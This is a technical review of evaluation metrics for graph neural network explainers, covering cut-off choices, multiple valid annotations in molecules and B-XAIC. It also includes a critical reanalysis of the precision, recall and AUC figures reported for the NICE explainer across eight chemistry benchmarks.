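Raising the cut-off from 6 to 20 edges increased recall for top nodes from 0.65 to 0.98. But a house has only six edges, so the precision of a 20-edge explanation cannot exceed 6/20, or 0.30.

For the top nodes, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.65 when the cut-off is six edges, the size of the annotation. At 20 edges, precision falls to 0.29 and F1 to 0.45. On average, two of the 14 additional edges belong to the house and the other 12 are false positives.

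The larger cut-off is even less informative for Tree-Cycles. Since an average neighborhood has only 19 edges, a budget of 20 often includes all of them. An explainer can then reach a recall of 0.97 without any ability to select edges, which is why the table gives no precision for that row.

Himmelhuber and colleagues present the results at both cut-offs as a trade-off between compactness and completeness. However, their table contains only recall, although its caption mentions precision. In describing recall, they also mistakenly define false negatives as edges that are in the explanation but not in the annotation. Those edges are false positives, and putting them in the denominator would give precision.

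The published value of 0.98 at 20 edges must be recall, because precision could not be above 0.30, so the error is in the wording and not in the calculation. The mistake still affects the paper's argument. The paper recommends recall as a way to account for an explanation's sparsity, but recall, unlike precision, never penalizes extra edges.

### Giving away the size of the annotation

Ying and colleagues set the size of the explanation to the size of the annotation on their synthetic datasets. They looked for the highest threshold that left at least that many edges, and they kept all edges tied at the threshold. For real datasets, where they had no such number, they set the size to 10. Luo, Cheng and colleagues likewise used the number of motif edges when they drew their example explanations.

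Himmelhuber and colleagues call this a leak of information. An explanation should show how many edges matter as well as which ones, and a cut-off of six gives the explainer that number in advance. Suppose one mask has six values near 0.9 and the rest near 0, while another declines smoothly from 0.9 to 0.1. If both rank the edges in the same order, a cut-off of six produces the same explanation and the same F1 for both, even though a user could see where to stop only from the first mask.

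On BA-Shapes, matching the cut-off to the size of the annotation leaks a single number, because every house has six edges. In a dataset whose annotations vary in size, matching it for each graph would leak a separate number every time.

Explainers that all receive the same cut-off can still be compared fairly on how they rank edges. The bias arises when some methods choose the size of their own explanations. *Zorro* gives an example on BA-Community, a dataset made of two BA-Shapes graphs with added node features. The Zorro method chooses its explanation size, while the competitors that output scores received a budget of five nodes, the exact size of a house. The best gradient-based method had an accuracy of 0.96 against 0.90 for Zorro, and the paper cites the known size as one reason. An empty explanation had an accuracy of 0.84 in the same experiment.

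Testing several budgets at least shows how much the results depend on the choice. Lucic and colleagues tested GNNExplainer with budgets from one to six edges. Its accuracy on BA-Shapes, as they define it, fell from 0.52 with one edge to 0.24 with six. Even the highest-scoring edge was therefore inside a house only about half the time.

Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off by grid search on a test set, which means trying a range of values and keeping the best. This leaves open what "best" means. A search that maximises recall will select the largest explanation available. One that maximises F1 needs annotated edges and will probably find a value close to six anyway. The search should also use different graphs from the final scoring, because otherwise the annotation influences the result a second time.

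### When a triangle is enough

Choosing a cut-off of six also means assuming that the model needs the whole house. Himmelhuber and colleagues tested this by giving their target model only parts of the house around a middle node. The complete house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the triangle and the square.

An explainer that returned only the triangle would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. With the square, recall would be 0.67 and F1 0.8. In both cases, recall and F1 are lower because the explainer left out edges that the model often did not need. If the explainer must return exactly six edges, it also has to fill the remaining places, and the mask may contain little information about which edges to choose.

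They also measured the entropy of the model's prediction, where lower values mean more certainty:

| Input to the model | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| House only | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Whole neighborhood | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Explained node only | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For top nodes, the model's confidence was hardly higher with the house as input than with the node alone. For middle nodes, the whole neighborhood worked slightly better than the house. The house fully determines the labels by design, but for this model it was not the best evidence for every label. Other models may not use the planted motif at all.

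Himmelhuber and colleagues propose finding a better annotation by testing several candidate motifs on the target model for each type of node, then annotating the one with the lowest entropy and the most correct predictions. The annotation would match the model more closely but would no longer be independent of it, and a person would still have to choose the candidates. This method could also favor GNNExplainer, which minimizes nearly the same quantity.

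### Explanations that change the prediction

Given only the explanation that remains after the cut-off, the target model may predict a different class than it does from the full neighborhood. Himmelhuber and colleagues call this a label flip. With a cut-off of six edges, label flips occurred for 66% of GNNExplainer's explanations of top nodes.

Explanations for the top nodes of the house agreed best with the annotation of any in the study, with a PR AUC of 0.69 and a recall of 0.65. Scoring against the annotation would therefore rank them first among the three positions in the house, although two thirds of them were not sufficient for the model's prediction.

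Across all of BA-Shapes, Himmelhuber and colleagues report label flips for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations, 39% of CF-GNNExplainer's and 18% of PGExplainer's. The CF-GNNExplainer figure should be read with caution because a flip after removal is a success for that method. It produces counterfactual explanations, which are sets of edges whose removal should change the prediction.

Lucic and colleagues also report 0.39 for CF-GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes, but as the share of predictions that stayed the same after the removal, which means the other 61% flipped. Because the numbers are identical, Himmelhuber and colleagues may have taken theirs from that paper and reversed its meaning. Either way, it should not be ranked alongside the other two as if all three measured the same failure.

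Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest checking whether each explanation changes the predicted label and, if it does, moving on to the next best one. This ensures that the chosen explanation is sufficient for the predicted class, though it may agree less well with the annotated house.

Results from an untrained network point to another weakness of the planted motif. *Zorro* scored explanations on BA-Community at several stages of the target model's training. A simple gradient method had a precision of 0.94 when the model's weights were still random and 0.87 after full training. GNNExplainer's precision fell from 0.50 to 0.40.

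An untrained model has learned nothing about houses, so its agreement with the annotation must come from something else, likely distance. All the nodes of a house are within two steps of each other, and a network that passes messages between neighbors tends to be sensitive to nearby nodes whatever its weights. High precision on this kind of dataset can therefore come partly from the position of the motif.

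### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Planted motifs are still in use. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) includes BA-Shapes among its datasets, and *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also uses synthetic graphs. Both papers report validity, which is how often the edits change the prediction, along with the edits' size, minimality and proximity to the motif.

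Reporting size is important because, according to the second of these papers, more edits make a changed prediction more likely. In the experiments by Lucic and colleagues on BA-Shapes, the random baseline changed every prediction but removed an average of 503 edges, while CF-GNNExplainer changed 61% of predictions and removed an average of 2.39.

Some recent work no longer bases the cut-off on the size of the annotation. The 2026 study of NICE uses a fixed share of edges instead, and B-XAIC (2025) uses ROC AUC. The objection from BA-Shapes, that unannotated edges inflate the score, is weaker for B-XAIC because a drug-like molecule has dozens of bonds rather than a thousand.

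## Molecules with more than one valid explanation

Benzophenone has two benzene rings, both attached to the carbon of a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen). Without the hydrogens, its graph has 15 edges: six in each ring and three around the carbonyl carbon. The Benzene task is to decide whether a molecule has at least one benzene ring. Benzophenone does, and either ring is enough to show it.

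An explanation that consists of one complete ring can get two different scores, depending on the rule. The union rule combines both rings into one annotation of 12 edges. The best-match rule scores the explanation against each ring separately and keeps the result with the higher F1.

| Explanation | Edges | Precision, union | Recall, union | F1, union | Precision, best match | Recall, best match | F1, best match |
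|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ring | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of each ring | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both rings | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Whole molecule | 15 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.571 |

Under the union rule, an explanation that marks half of each ring scores as well as one that marks a complete ring, even though the two halves do not contain a benzene ring. An explanation that marks the whole molecule scores higher than either.

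When an explanation stays inside one ring, the choice of rule affects recall but not precision, because only the size of the annotation changes. In a molecule with n separate rings, a one-ring explanation scored against their union has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/n and an F1 of 2/(n + 1).

Under the best-match rule, precision and recall must come from the same structure. For example, a five-edge explanation that covers all of a two-edge group and half of a six-edge ring has an F1 of 0.571 against the group and 0.545 against the ring. Combining the higher precision (0.6, from the ring) with the higher recall (1, from the group) would give 0.75, which is not the F1 against either structure.

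### What the label requires

The right rule depends on how the structures determine the label.

| Label | Example | Suitable scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Any one structure suffices | Benzene | Best match over single structures |
| Two kinds of structure are required | Alkane-Carbonyl, Fluoride-Carbonyl | Best match over pairs |
| Structures must be counted | Rings-Count | Best match over large enough groups if the count is reached, union if not |
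| No structure is present | Benzene, negative molecules | A separate test |

A positive molecule in the Fluoride-Carbonyl dataset contains both fluorine and a carbonyl group. If it has one carbon–fluorine bond and one carbon–oxygen double bond, an explanation that includes only the double bond has a recall of 0.5. That score is correct, because a carbonyl group alone would not make the label positive. Treating the two bonds as alternative explanations would wrongly raise recall to 1.

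A molecule with two bonds of each kind has four valid pairs. An explanation that shows one pair has a recall of 0.5 against the union of all four bonds and 1 against the best-matching pair. Agarwal and colleagues accept combinations of the two groups. Luo and colleagues describe the annotation for Alkane-Carbonyl as the union of the alkane chain and the carbonyl group, which is equivalent when a molecule has one of each.

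The Rings-Count label indicates whether a molecule has more than four rings. An explanation needs all the rings if the molecule has exactly five, but if it has seven, any five are enough, and there are 21 ways to choose them. If the seven rings are separate and equal in size, an explanation containing five of them has a union recall of 0.714 and an F1 of 0.833, even though it fully justifies the label.

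For a molecule with three rings, the natural annotation is the union of all three. No selection of rings can prove that there are no others, but a count has to include every ring. B-XAIC seems to annotate molecules this way. About 70% of its molecules are negative for this task, but only 1.34% have nothing to annotate, presumably those without any rings.

### Best match in GraphXAI

GraphXAI, the software library of Agarwal and colleagues, uses the best-match rule. Its accuracy measure is the highest Jaccard index over all valid annotations:

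accuracy = max over valid annotations A of J(explanation, A)

For benzophenone, this gives 1 for one ring, 0.5 for both rings and 0.333 for half of each.

The rule suits the library's budget of 25%. An average molecule in the Benzene dataset has about 21 atoms, so an atom-level explanation within this budget contains five. The highest possible Jaccard index is then 5/6, or 0.83, against one ring, but only 5/12, or 0.42, against the union of two rings.

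The library also measures unfaithfulness, with a fidelity test that compares the class probabilities for the explanation alone with the original ones:

unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Lower values are better.

| Explainer | Accuracy, Benzene | Unfaithfulness, Benzene | Accuracy, Fluoride-Carbonyl | Unfaithfulness, Fluoride-Carbonyl |
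|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.371 | 0.513 | 0.008 | 0.466 |
| Plain gradient | 0.122 | 0.262 | 0.132 | 0.210 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.044 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.174 |
| Random selection | 0.108 | 0.513 | 0.087 | 0.440 |

On Benzene, ranking the methods by agreement with the annotated rings nearly reverses their ranking by faithfulness to the model. SubgraphX agreed best with the rings, but its explanations preserved the model's prediction no better than random selections did. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on a path from a blank input to the real one, preserved the prediction best but agreed with the rings less than chance. Some of this may be due to the fidelity test, which can be unreliable on such small fragments, but allowing for several valid rings clearly did not make the two rankings match.

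SubgraphX had the highest accuracy on Benzene but almost zero on Fluoride-Carbonyl. It searches for connected subgraphs, and a small connected subgraph often cannot include both a fluorine atom and a distant carbonyl group. This explains a low score, but not why it is so far below the score of random selection.

### ShapeGGen and large annotated structures

Agarwal and colleagues also wrote ShapeGGen, an artificial graph generator, to avoid redundant explanations. It inserts copies of a motif into a large graph and labels each node by the number of motifs that touch its immediate neighborhood. In the standard version, the motif is a house, and the model must distinguish nodes with one nearby house from nodes with two.

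ShapeGGen gives each node a single annotation, the union of all motifs within reach of the target model. A three-layer model reaches three steps, but the label depends only on motifs one step away. A house motif that begins two steps from the node does not affect its label, but the annotation still includes the part of the house within three steps. An explainer that returns only the house responsible for the label therefore loses recall.

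The edge explanations for these graphs show the same conflict as those for the Benzene molecules. SubgraphX had the highest Jaccard index of the three explainers tested, 0.271, and the highest unfaithfulness, 0.548. PGExplainer scored lowest on both, at 0.117 and 0.171. Random edges scored 0.135 and 0.419.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that explainers fail on graphs with large annotated structures. They compared houses with triangles and found that explanations were about 60% less unfaithful for triangles. This comparison measured faithfulness, so it does not show that explainers match large annotations less well. The two datasets also differ in class balance and in how strongly the node features indicate the label. For the houses, the paper gives an average unfaithfulness of 0.75, which is higher than any score in its result tables for that dataset. The size of the effect is therefore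 uncertain, but the direction is plausible because an explanation of fixed size can include a whole triangle more easily than a whole house.

### Scoring an explanation when there is nothing to find

Proszewska and colleagues argue that an explainer should treat all atoms and bonds alike when a molecule lacks the pattern in question. B-XAIC tests this by looking for outliers:

1. Find the lower and upper quartiles of the bond scores, the values that cut off the lowest and the highest quarter.
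2. Subtract the lower quartile from the upper one to get the interquartile range.
3. Give the explanation 0 if any bond lies more than 1.5 times this range below the lower quartile or above the upper one. Otherwise, give it 1.

The test needs no cut-off on the scores themselves. This matters because one explainer may score every atom in a negative molecule near 0, while another scores every atom at about 4.5. Multiplying all scores by a constant, or adding one to them, does not change the result.

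The drawback of that flexibility is that an explanation fails if 39 bonds have a score of 0.500 and one has 0.501, because the interquartile range is zero and both limits are 0.500. An explanation that gives half the bonds 1 and the other half 0 passes, because the quartiles are 0 and 1 and the limits are −1.5 and 2.5. Proszewska and colleagues present passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

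The multiplier of 1.5 is a convention, and it affects the scores a great deal. When its bonds are tested with this multiplier, GNNExplainer passes for 56% of molecules on average. It passes for 26% with a multiplier of 1 and for 95% with a multiplier of 3.

Molecules with nothing to annotate also affect reported base rates. In B-XAIC, the annotation covers 31.4% of the bonds in molecules with an indole (a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring containing nitrogen). Luo and colleagues report 11.54% for the same task. Their figure is lower because it counts molecules without an indole as zero, and only about 36.7% of the molecules have one.

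### What B-XAIC found

B-XAIC annotates the atoms and bonds of every matching pattern. Three of its seven tasks concern single atoms (boron, phosphorus and halogens) and have no annotated bonds. The other four concern indole, ring counting, rings with more than six atoms, and PAINS, a list of 480 structural alerts for compounds that tend to give false positives in drug screening.

The table gives results for bonds, averaged over these four tasks. The target model is a GIN, the type of graph network that performed best.

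| Explainer | AUROC, bonds annotated | Share passing, nothing annotated |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| FlowX | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.59 | 0.56 |

PGExplainer was best at finding real patterns, but it almost always singled out some bonds even when there was no pattern. FlowX, which traces messages through the network, and GNNExplainer made this mistake less often but were worse at finding real patterns. Luo and colleagues report that the later method NICE reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84 on these tasks.

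The paper also averages the two columns, which can be misleading. An explainer that gave every bond the same score would pass every outlier test and have an AUROC of 0.5. Its average would be 0.75, higher than that of any combination of model and edge explainer in the study. Proszewska and colleagues rightly treat the separate scores as their main results.

The target model could be the cause of low agreement, so the researchers replaced the annotated atoms with carbon and ran the model again. Measured against the original labels, the model's F1 for indole fell from 99.3% to 8.6%, which suggests that it had relied on the indole. For PAINS, F1 fell only from 94.0% to 39.6%, so the model could still recognize some positives. The researchers didn't run this check on the ring tasks, presumably because carbon atoms can form the same rings.

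They also computed exact Shapley values for the model on small molecules. An atom's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over every order in which the atoms could be added. These values separated indole atoms from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98, but for PAINS the average AUROC was 0.77 and the lowest for a single molecule was 0.10. Because the values were exact, the mismatch must come from the model or from what Shapley values measure. An approximate explainer that reproduced them would score just as badly against the annotation.

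### Whether an explanation should include every structure

Agreement with the union is a reasonable goal if an explanation should describe everything the model used. A graph neural network applies the same functions to every atom. The two rings of benzophenone have identical surroundings, so the model computes identical vectors for them and the pooling step treats them alike. An explainer that returns only one ring wrongly implies that the model treats the two rings differently.

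The label rule itself gives some support to this view. Proszewska and colleagues describe each task as a game in which a set of atoms has a value of 1 if it satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. For two separate rings, A and B, the value is:

value = [A is complete] + [B is complete] − [A and B are both complete]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the atoms it involves, so each of the 12 ring atoms gets 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12 of the credit for the label.

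But by the same formula, one ring is enough. Ring A alone already gives the full value of 1, and the negative term cancels whatever the second ring would add, so one ring completely explains why the molecule is positive. Many explainers look for this kind of explanation. GNNExplainer's size penalty, for instance, favors dropping the second ring if the prediction stays the same without it. The union rule then gives the method a lower score for returning the smaller explanation it was designed to find.

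Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, favor complete explanations. Their explainer, MAGE, searches for several connected motifs at once, and they report that it highlighted both nitro groups in a molecule where other methods did not. They evaluate it with adjusted mutual information, a measure from cluster analysis that also reflects whether an explainer separates the motifs. This addresses a weakness of the union rule, which cannot distinguish one complete ring from two half rings.

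MAGE scored 0.998 both on artificial graphs whose label requires a house and a grid and on those where either is enough. SubgraphX scored 0.494 and 0.526, respectively. However, Bui and colleagues set the numbers of motifs and nodes from the annotation. MAGE could find all the motifs when given their number, but the experiment did not test whether it could determine that number itself.

The best choice of explanation also depends on its purpose. A chemist who wants to remove every group that might make a compound mutagenic needs the union of the valid explanations, because one overlooked group could keep the compound mutagenic. For only checking a prediction, a chemist may prefer a single group that is easy to inspect.

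Neither rule works well for explanations based on removal. Deleting one bond from each ring of benzophenone leaves no benzene ring, which reverses the correct answer. Yet those two bonds have an F1 of only 0.286 against the union and 0.25 against the best match.

Best match penalizes an explainer for showing both rings, and it makes lucky guesses more likely when a molecule has many valid structures. One bond picked at random from a ten-bond molecule has a 10% chance of matching a single annotated bond, but a 30% chance if three such bonds are valid alternatives. The random baseline therefore has to be scored with best match too. Both rules also fail if the model relies on a cue outside every annotation.

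For tasks where any one structure suffices, a compromise is to measure precision against the union of the structures and recall against the structure that the explanation covers best. For benzophenone, an explanation containing one ring or both rings then has an F1 of 1, while one containing half of each ring has an F1 of 0.667. Because one ring scores the same as both, the score cannot show whether an explainer left out a ring the model used.

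## Eight chemistry benchmarks scored at a fixed share of edges

Luo and colleagues compared ten explainers on eight chemistry tasks. They trained a GIN as the target model for each task, had every explainer rank the bonds of each test molecule, and compared the top 30% with the annotated bonds. All scores in this section are percentages, averaged over five random seeds.

One of the ten explainers ranks bonds at random. Saliency and Guided Backpropagation use gradients. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and ReFine learn masks, and D4Explainer generates explanations with a diffusion model. ProxyExplainer queries the target model on generated graphs that resemble its training data, and ConfExplainer corrects for unreliable model responses. The tenth is NICE, the paper's own method.

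### How NICE scores edges

Luo and colleagues object that masking an edge also shrinks its messages, and that the shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. A changed prediction may then reflect weaker signals in general, not the loss of information from a particular edge. NICE instead mixes each message m with random noise ε of the same length:

new message = √ρ × m + √(1 − ρ) × ε

The gate ρ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the original message), and the message's average squared length is the same for every value. A small neural network learns to open the gates as little as possible while preserving the prediction. NICE then opens all the gates gradually from 0 to their learned values. An edge's score is how much its gate contributed to restoring the prediction as the gates opened.

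### Benzene: a recall of 97% from larger explanations

| Explainer | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | 77.10 | 82.60 | 78.49 | 86.62 |
| ConfExplainer | 73.46 | 76.38 | 73.45 | 82.74 |
| PGExplainer | 66.20 | 66.77 | 64.96 | 76.40 |
| D4Explainer | 47.48 | 96.83 | 61.91 | 71.36 |
| GNNExplainer | 19.68 | 50.71 | 25.88 | 61.68 |
| Random | 29.90 | 32.71 | 30.80 | 51.94 |

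D4Explainer found almost every annotated bond, but more than half of the bonds it returned were not annotated. Recall divided by precision gives the size of an explanation relative to the annotation. This ratio is 2.04 for D4Explainer and 1.07 for NICE, so D4Explainer's explanations were about twice as large as NICE's. They should be the same size if both methods kept 30% of the bonds in the same molecules.

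The ratio is only a rough guide for averaged scores, but the AUC supports the same conclusion. Every annotated bond inside an explanation outranks every unannotated bond outside it, so AUC must be at least recall × (1 − false-positive rate). Based on the random precision, about 30% of the bonds are annotated. If D4Explainer had kept 30% of the bonds and found 97% of the annotated ones, very few of the bonds it kept would have been false positives, and its AUC would be at least 95. The published AUC is 71.36, which is possible if the explanations contained about 61% of the bonds, the size the ratio implies.

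An explanation twice the size of its annotation can have an F1 of at most about 66. D4Explainer's 61.91 is close to that limit, so its low F1 is mostly due to the size of its explanations.

GNNExplainer's scores are harder to explain because its precision is below random but its recall is above random. This is impossible for a single molecule and a fixed budget, since both measures depend on the number of bonds shared by the explanation and the annotation. A larger explanation wouldn't account for the scores either. The ratio of 2.58 would mean that the explanation contained 77% of all bonds, and a random selection of that size would have a recall of 77, not 51. Perhaps the precision and recall come from different sets of molecules.

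The same calculation for the three other older datasets turns up more outliers:

| Recall / precision | GNNExplainer | ReFine | D4Explainer | Other seven explainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 2.58 | 1.05 | 2.04 | 1.01–1.13 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 2.42 | 14.5 | 5.97 | 5.92–6.56 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 2.57 | 3.38 | 2.00 | 1.65–1.90 |
| Mutagenicity | 2.43 | 1.17 | 2.45 | 1.85–2.54 |

The last column leaves out Saliency on Alkane-Carbonyl because the ratio is undefined when an explainer finds no annotated bonds. Seven of the ten explainers are consistent with a common budget on each dataset, while the other three are inconsistent with one on some datasets.

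### Alkane-Carbonyl: seven bonds to find one

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | 16.10 | 97.64 | 27.31 | 85.59 |
| GNNExplainer | 24.84 | 59.99 | 32.16 | 67.22 |
| Random | 5.17 | 33.89 | 8.90 | 52.05 |
| Limit with 30% of bonds | 17.2 | 100 | 29.4 | 100 |

NICE is far ahead on recall and AUC, while GNNExplainer is ahead on precision and F1. F1 alone would make NICE look as if it had failed on this task.

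An average molecule in the dataset has about 23 bonds. A 30% budget allows seven, and a random precision of 5.17% implies that only about one of the 23 is annotated. An alkane chain and a carbonyl group would normally have more bonds than that, so the annotation may cover only part of the pattern. NICE almost always included the annotated bonds, but it had to add about six others to fill the budget. Its precision and F1 are both within about 7% of the highest values possible at this budget.

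GNNExplainer exceeds both limits, so it cannot have kept 30% of the bonds. Judging by its ratio of 2.42, it probably kept 12.5%, or about three bonds per molecule. Because its explanations are smaller, its higher F1 does not show that it would choose better bonds at the same size.

The budget is also too large to separate the best methods. NICE, PGExplainer, D4Explainer and ConfExplainer all have recall between 93 and 98. The test set has only 113 molecules, about a third of them positive, so the spread between these four amounts to one or two molecules.

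### Rings-Count and comparisons across datasets

In Rings-Count, by contrast, most bonds are annotated, because most bonds in a drug-like molecule belong to rings. Random selection has a precision of 68.52, which means that about 68.52% of the bonds are annotated. An explanation with 30% of the bonds can therefore contain at most 30/68.52, or 43.8%, of the annotated ones. NICE's recall of 44.26 can slightly exceed this limit because the limit is calculated from an average, and molecules with few ring bonds allow a higher recall. This recall is close to the highest possible, even though it is much lower than NICE's 83 on Benzene.

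The next table compares NICE's F1 with that of random selection and with the highest F1 possible at a 30% budget. The annotated share is the precision of random selection. The last column puts NICE's F1 on a scale where random selection is 0 and that maximum is 100.

| Task | Annotated share | Random F1 | NICE F1 | Highest possible F1 | Progress from random to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 5.2 | 8.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 90 |
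| Mutagenicity | 15.6 | 20.1 | 53.9 | 68.4 | 70 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 19.2 | 24.5 | 65.5 | 78.1 | 76 |
| Benzene | 29.9 | 30.8 | 78.5 | 99.8 | 69 |
| Indole | 31.5 | 29.5 | 68.7 | 97.6 | 58 |
| PAINS | 31.7 | 29.0 | 59.4 | 97.2 | 45 |
| Rings-Count | 68.5 | 41.2 | 59.5 | 60.9 | 93 |

NICE has nearly the same F1 on PAINS and Rings-Count, but that score is almost at the limit on Rings-Count and less than halfway there on PAINS. Its F1 is lowest on Alkane-Carbonyl, although its progress toward the limit there is the second highest.

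These limits are approximate because they use the average annotated share for every molecule. The true limits for Benzene, Indole and PAINS are lower, since a 30% budget is too large for some of their molecules and too small for others. NICE's progress on these tasks is therefore somewhat better than the table shows, but the correction is unlikely to close the gap between PAINS and Rings-Count.

Luo and colleagues also average F1 over all eight tasks, which gives 58.9 for NICE and 52.5 for ConfExplainer, the next best method. In this average, two points on Alkane-Carbonyl (10% of the available range) count the same as two points on Benzene (only 3%).

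### Which molecules the scores include

Luo and colleagues also publish the share of edges that are annotated in each dataset, which they describe as an average over the graphs in the evaluation. The precision of random selection should match this share, but for most datasets it is far higher.

| Task | Published share | Positive molecules | Published share / positive fraction | Random precision | Random recall |
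|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 3.78 | 36.20 | 10.4 | 15.58 | 39.52 |
| Benzene | 13.17 | 50.00 | 26.3 | 29.90 | 32.71 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 1.46 | 33.33 | 4.4 | 5.17 | 33.89 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 2.69 | 17.61 | 15.3 | 19.23 | 35.55 |
| Indole | 11.54 | 36.70 | 31.4 | 31.46 | 29.93 |
| PAINS | 10.34 | 32.94 | 31.4 | 31.74 | 29.88 |
| Rings-Count | 61.00 | 30.20 | – | 68.52 | 30.00 |
| Rings-Max | 46.48 | 5.65 | – | 30.96 | 40.11 |

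The published shares for Indole and PAINS seem to include molecules without annotations as zeros, which is why they are lower than the 31.4% that Proszewska and colleagues report for both tasks. Dividing the published shares by the fraction of positive molecules gives almost exactly the random precision, so the precision scores probably exclude molecules without annotations.

Nearly every molecule in Rings-Count has annotated bonds, so zeros cannot explain that gap. The scores may cover only positive molecules, which have more than four rings and are likely to have more of their bonds annotated.

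The four older datasets have a different discrepancy. With a 30% budget, random recall should be 30, as it is for Indole, PAINS and Rings-Count, but on these four it ranges from 33 to 40. Random precision is also higher than the corrected share, and both excesses are largest on Mutagenicity. Best-match scoring would have this effect, because it gives a random explanation several chances to match. Random AUC is also above 50 on these datasets, reaching 55.47 on Mutagenicity. Luo and colleagues accept each separate benzene ring as a valid explanation, but they do not describe how they choose among the rings.

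Rings-Max fits none of these patterns, so the table of limits leaves it out. Its annotated share is 46.48% in the published table, 30.96% judging by the precision of random explanations, and 25.1% according to Proszewska and colleagues. Random explanations have a recall of 40.11 but an AUC of only 50.47, so best-match scoring is probably not the cause. The explanations may have contained about 40% of the bonds.

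All of this is inferred from averages. The comparison still matters because, at the published share of 11.54% annotated edges for Indole, an explanation that selects 30% of all edges would have a precision of at most about 38%, well below NICE's 72.29%.

### Whether NICE's lead depends on the cut-off

Luo and colleagues argue that NICE's higher recall and AUC reflect better coverage and ranking "rather than relying on a favorable selection threshold". Recall cannot support this claim because they calculate it at the 30% cut-off. AUC could support it because it measures ranking without a cut-off, and they write that they calculate it from the full scores.

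However, many of the published AUC values are close to what the cut explanations alone would give. If every bond in the explanation has a score of 1 and every other bond has a score of 0, then

AUC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2

Saliency on Alkane-Carbonyl is a good test because none of the annotated bonds are in the top 30% of edges. AUC computed from the full scores could be anywhere from 0 to about 68, depending on where those bonds rank among the remaining edges. The formula gives 34.2, and the published value is 34.32.

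The table applies the formula to two other tasks, using the published precision and recall:

| Explainer | PAINS, formula | PAINS, published | Rings-Count, formula | Rings-Count, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.0 | 49.97 | 50.0 | 50.01 |
| Saliency | 65.8 | 67.33 | 46.3 | 45.95 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 66.4 | 66.93 | 47.2 | 46.85 |
| GNNExplainer | 57.6 | 58.12 | 61.7 | 62.97 |
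| PGExplainer | 62.8 | 64.44 | 63.3 | 63.53 |
| ReFine | 68.4 | 68.90 | 63.4 | 65.65 |
| D4Explainer | 58.1 | 57.36 | 64.5 | 63.25 |
| ProxyExplainer | 55.3 | 57.26 | 63.3 | 63.38 |
| ConfExplainer | 69.5 | 69.93 | 63.2 | 75.49 |
| NICE | 70.1 | 76.49 | 67.1 | 83.17 |

On PAINS, the formula comes within about two points of the published value for every explainer except NICE. On Rings-Count, the exceptions are NICE and ConfExplainer. Explainers whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1 would also produce this pattern, but gradient methods such as Saliency rarely give such scores.

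NICE's F1 also looks different on PAINS, Rings-Count and Rings-Max, where it is exactly the harmonic mean of its average precision and average recall. Every other explainer's F1 is lower than the harmonic mean of its own averages, as expected when F1 is averaged over molecules, except for random selection on Rings-Max. NICE's AUC also exceeds the formula's value by the most on these three tasks. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that its results there were calculated differently from most of the others.

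The choice of calculation matters most on PAINS. NICE's AUC lead over ConfExplainer would shrink from 6.6 points to 0.6 if both AUCs came from the cut explanations, and its F1 lead would shrink from 3.3 points to 1.1 if both F1 scores came from average precision and recall. ConfExplainer has the higher precision on this task, 59.08 against 57.04.

NICE has the highest recall on seven of the eight tasks, which is good evidence that it agrees well with the annotation at this budget. To show that its lead holds at other budgets, Luo and colleagues would need to report precision and recall at several cut-offs. They did vary the budget from 10% to 90% in their fidelity test, where NICE's advantage was greatest for small explanations and narrowed as more edges were kept.

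### The same explainers in other studies

Luo and colleagues write that their evaluation follows Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paradigm Shift of GNN Explainer from Label Space to Prototypical Representation Space*, a study with several of the same authors. It introduces IDEA, a way of training explainers to match the target model's internal representation of a graph and not just its predicted label. Four of the datasets and five of the explainers appear in both studies, but the precision scores are very different:

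| Precision | Benzene, Yin and colleagues | Benzene, Luo and colleagues | Alkane-Carbonyl, Yin and colleagues | Alkane-Carbonyl, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxyExplainer | 59.1 | 48.5 | 32.6 | 8.5 |
| ReFine | 19.5 | 42.8 | 13.0 | 6.2 |
| PGExplainer | 44.8 | 66.2 | 7.6 | 15.5 |
| D4Explainer | 35.4 | 47.5 | 1.1 | 15.7 |
| GNNExplainer | 19.0 | 19.7 | 1.0 | 24.8 |

On Alkane-Carbonyl, the ranking is almost exactly reversed, possibly for several reasons. Yin and colleagues explain a three-layer GCN, a different type of graph network. They use all 4,337 molecules of the mutagenicity dataset, and their target model is 83% accurate on it. Luo and colleagues use the filtered set of 1,768 molecules and report 100% accuracy. The two studies also list different numbers of Alkane-Carbonyl molecules, 4,326 and 1,125.

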